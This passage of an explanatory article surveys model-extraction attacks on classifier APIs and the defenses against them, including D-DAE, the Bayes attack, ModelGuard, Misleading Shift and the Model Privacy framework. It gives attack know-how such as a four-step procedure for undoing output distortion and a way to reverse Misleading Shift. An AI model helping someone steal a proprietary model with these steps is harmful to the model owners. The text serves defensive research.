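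| Prediction poisoning (MAD), limit 0.8 | 89.5% | 58.0% | 79.2% |

The strongest setting of each defense looks useful against the Knockoff attack, because the clone loses 16 to 19 points. However, both defenses hurt the owner's service more than the clone from the newer attack. With Adaptive Misinformation, the clone lost 6.1 points and the owner lost 6.4. With MAD, the clone lost 1.2 points and the owner lost 2.1.

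Most of the attack's resistance to Adaptive Misinformation came from the averaging. Without it, the clone's accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 was 61.8%. The paper's description of the defense omits Kariyappa and Qureshi's training on outliers, so the tested version may have been weaker than theirs. The comparison also covers only one ten-class dataset, for which labels alone are known to be enough to train a good clone.

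### Identifying the defense and undoing it

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, instead tried to recover the scores. Their attack first works out which defense an API is using and then reverses it. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024), a journal paper, uses the same two-part design.

The detector is a model that has learned how distorted answers, as a group, differ from undistorted ones. The differences are often obvious. For example, rounded scores stop after a decimal or two, and strong reverse sigmoid rarely returns a score near 1. The researchers trained the detector by meta-learning, in which a model trains on many related tasks so that it can handle a new one, in this case an API that was not in its training data.

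Once the attacker knows the defense, the restoring part takes four steps:

1. Train some small classifiers, called shadow models, on public data. Their true scores are open to view.
2. Apply the defense to those scores, which gives pairs of distorted and clean answers.
3. Train a network to turn the distorted answer in each pair into the clean one.
4. Run the API's answers through this network and train the clone on the results.

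Lee's group had needed true answers from the protected model to train a similar network, but an attacker can use shadow models to make the training pairs without those answers.

In the journal paper's tests on five datasets against four defenses, the attack improved the clone's accuracy by up to 82.42%. If that maximum is in percentage points, the defense must have held that clone's accuracy below 18%, so typical gains were probably much smaller. The attack also showed promising results against unknown defenses on commercial services hosted by Microsoft Azure and Face++.

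Tang's group ran their own version of D-DAE, with 20 shadow models and a million training pairs. They left out the detector because they assumed the attacker already knew the defense. On images of 256 kinds of everyday object, MAD had lowered the Knockoff clone's accuracy from 83.0% to 66.2%, and D-DAE raised it back to 80.2%. D-DAE did less well on the bird images.

### The average of all possible true answers

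Tang's group also built a stronger method for recovering the API's true answers, called the Bayes attack. The attacker makes a large table of possible true answers, works out what the API would return for each, and finds the entries that match the answer received. The average of the true answers in those entries is the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

The garden camera shows why this works on reverse sigmoid. Four different sets of true scores lead to the published answer fox 0.662, dog 0.167, cat 0.172:

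| | Fox | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| | 0.882 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| | 0.961 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| | 0.860 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| Average | 0.901 | 0.048 | 0.051 |

The attacker can't tell which row is true, but this makes little difference because the average of the rows is within an L1 distance of about 0.12 of every row. The published answer is at least 0.39 away from each of them.

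A complete table is impossible with 200 classes, so the researchers filled theirs with answers close to the model's true ones, which a real attacker would not have. The researchers point out that the attacker still doesn't know which true answer belongs to which picture, and that they deliberately spread the entries out. Even so, the results show what a nearly ideal restorer might achieve, while D-DAE is closer to what an attacker could do today.

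### Distortions that cannot be undone

Tang's group used these attacks to design ModelGuard, which has two versions. ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker trusts the published scores, so it picks the scores that would do the most harm in that case. ModelGuard-S assumes an ideal restorer, so it publishes the same answer for many true answers and the attacker can't tell them apart.

For each class, ModelGuard-S keeps an ordered list of answers it has already used. It publishes the first answer on the list that is within a set L1 distance of the true answer. If none is close enough, it publishes the true answer and adds it to the end of the list.

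Suppose the limit for the garden camera is 0.5. The first fox picture scores (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), so the API publishes those scores and lists them. A second picture scores (0.88, 0.07, 0.05), which is 0.36 from the first entry, so the API returns the first picture's scores. A third scores (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which is 0.56 from the first entry, so it becomes the second entry. If someone then sends the second picture again, its scores are closer to the new entry, but the API still returns the first.

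This rule exists because of the repeated-query test. Tang's group tested a version that always returned the nearest entry by sending the same 50,000 queries to the object classifier twice. As the list grew, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the two answers for those pictures reduced the error in the attacker's estimate from 0.300 to 0.193. With the ordered list, the same picture always gets the same answer.

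The theory behind ModelGuard-S is a limit on any restorer. For $N$ queries and $C$ classes, let $Y$ be the true scores, $\hat Y$ the published ones and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's reconstruction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde Y-Y\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid\hat Y)\right),$$

where $h(Y\mid\hat Y)$, the conditional entropy, measures how uncertain the true scores remain after the attacker has seen the published ones. ModelGuard-S tries to keep this uncertainty as high as the distortion limit allows.

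The table shows the accuracy of Knockoff clones of the bird classifier. The last column gives the highest accuracy from any of the attacks Tang's group tried, which also included training on labels and averaging over altered copies.

| Defense | Thief trusts the scores | D-DAE | Bayes attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 57.7% | 61.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
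| MAD, label-preserving | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 52.1% | 39.1% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.3% | 46.1% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Top label only | 49.1% | 48.9% | 33.8% | 53.3% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 45.5% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

ModelGuard-W is the best defense in the first column by a wide margin, but one of the weaker ones in the last. A model owner would have chosen it after testing only against attackers who train on the API's predictions without trying to correct them.

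The Bayes result for Adaptive Misinformation is somewhat doubtful. That defense's false scores contain little information about the true ones, but they may have served as identifiers that let the attacker find the right entries in a table already filled with nearly true answers. D-DAE, which had no such table, made the clone worse.

ModelGuard-S protects the bird classifier slightly less well than returning only labels, but honest clients still get usable scores. The scores have an L1 distortion of at most 1.0, whereas a bare label can be off by almost 2. For clients who use the scores to spot unfamiliar inputs, ModelGuard-S kept the AUROC at 0.8 or higher with distortion limits up to 0.75, while bare labels gave 0.5. On CIFAR-10, where labels alone are enough to train a good clone, the best attack on ModelGuard-S still produced one with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for the best attack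 on an undefended model.

### Comparing defenses at equal loss

A defense that returns pure noise would pass every one of the six tests and be useless to customers. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) therefore compare defenses only when they do the same harm to honest clients. Their framework, called Model Privacy, measures the harm of a defense $M$ by its utility loss:

$$u_n(M)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_U\big(f^*(X_i),\tilde Y_i\big)\right].$$

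Here $X_1$ to $X_n$ are an honest client's queries, $f^*(X_i)$ is the model's true answer and $\tilde Y_i$ is the answer the API returns. The function $\ell_U$ measures how much a given difference between the two answers matters to that client. For a client who needs only labels, it can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the utility loss is the share of wrong answers. A bank that ranks payments by their scores would need another function. Reverse sigmoid can therefore cause almost no utility loss for the client who needs only labels and a large one for the bank.

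The framework measures protection by the clone's error when the attacker uses the best available strategy and the owner's model is the hardest of its type to copy. If two defenses reduce utility equally, the better one leaves the clone with the larger error.

One of the main results concerns two-class models with a straight boundary, whose API returns only labels. If the API flips each label at random with any fixed probability below one half, the clone's error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries, just as it does with no defense. If the API instead moves the whole boundary by a fixed amount, the clone's error stays at about the level of the utility loss, however many queries the attacker sends.

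For example, the lender approves incomes above 0.667. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, randomly flipping 10% of the labels does the same harm as raising the threshold to 0.767, since both make one answer in ten wrong. A thief can average away the flips and find the true threshold, but if the lender raises the threshold instead, the thief's clone learns 0.767 and is wrong as often as the API.

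The result describes how fast the error shrinks but leaves out constant factors, which can be large. If a defense flips 10% of labels, a thief needs about 1.6 times as many queries. The boundary layer flips 46.5% inside its zone, where a thief needs about 200 times as many. The raised threshold also has to stay secret, because a thief who knew that the lender had added 0.1 could subtract it.

Wang and colleagues tested several defenses on a language model that flags hateful comments, trained on about 160,000 examples. With no defense, an attacker could train a clone with 85% accuracy using 1,000 queries. Reverse sigmoid and random shuffling of some scores hardly slowed the attacker. Adaptive Misinformation had limited effect, especially when the attacker sent many comments or took them from the same source as the owner.

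Their own method, Misleading Shift, did much better. It adds a constant to the logarithm of the score for the class most common among the client's queries, then rescales the scores. If that class is "normal" and the constant is 1, a comment that the model scores as 0.65 toxic and 0.35 normal is returned as 0.41 toxic and 0.59 normal. Clones trained on such answers classified nearly everything as normal.

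However, the attacker in this experiment trained on the returned scores unmodified. An attacker who knew the constant could divide the "normal" score by $e$, about 2.718, then rescale the two scores to sum to 1 and recover the original 0.65 and 0.35. Misleading Shift would therefore fail the restoration test unless the owner kept the constant secret. Even then, an attacker might estimate it from comments whose correct scores are easy to guess.

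### What the early experiments had in common

Much of the evidence about these defenses comes from experiments on the same few image datasets. Of the 47 attack papers in Oliynyk's 2025 review, all on image classifiers, 38 used CIFAR-10 and 21 used MNIST, while only eight used CIFAR-100. Results do not always carry over even between small datasets. For example, an attack that sends random noise worked on MNIST classifiers but failed on CIFAR-10. Ten-class datasets such as these also make labels seem more useful to a thief, and withholding scores seem less effective, than they would be for a model with hundreds of classes.

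Most of the experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, a limit that researchers often set by the size of their datasets. A defense that works at 50,000 queries may fail at 500,000. The number of queries an attacker needs can also fall. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, clones trained on pictures from an image generator did about as well as earlier attacks that used no real data, with a hundredth as many queries. A defense that relies on attackers without real data sending millions of queries could stop working even if the API stays the same.

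Test results also depend on the clone's starting point. In Tang's experiments, the owner's model and the clone had the same design and both started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which favors the thief. Someone cloning a medical classifier might have no comparable pretrained network, so the same defense could protect that model better. But a defense tested only on clones trained from scratch may seem stronger than it is, as happened with entangled watermarks. Of the 47 papers, 29 did not say whether the clone was pretrained, so readers cannot tell how much of the clone's accuracy came from the API.

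These differences make it hard to rank defenses by comparing numbers from separate papers. When Oliynyk and colleagues grouped the attacks by what the attacker knows, the largest comparable group contained at most 11 papers. Similarly, researchers working on language models still mostly evaluate defenses and the ways around them in isolation, according to *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026).
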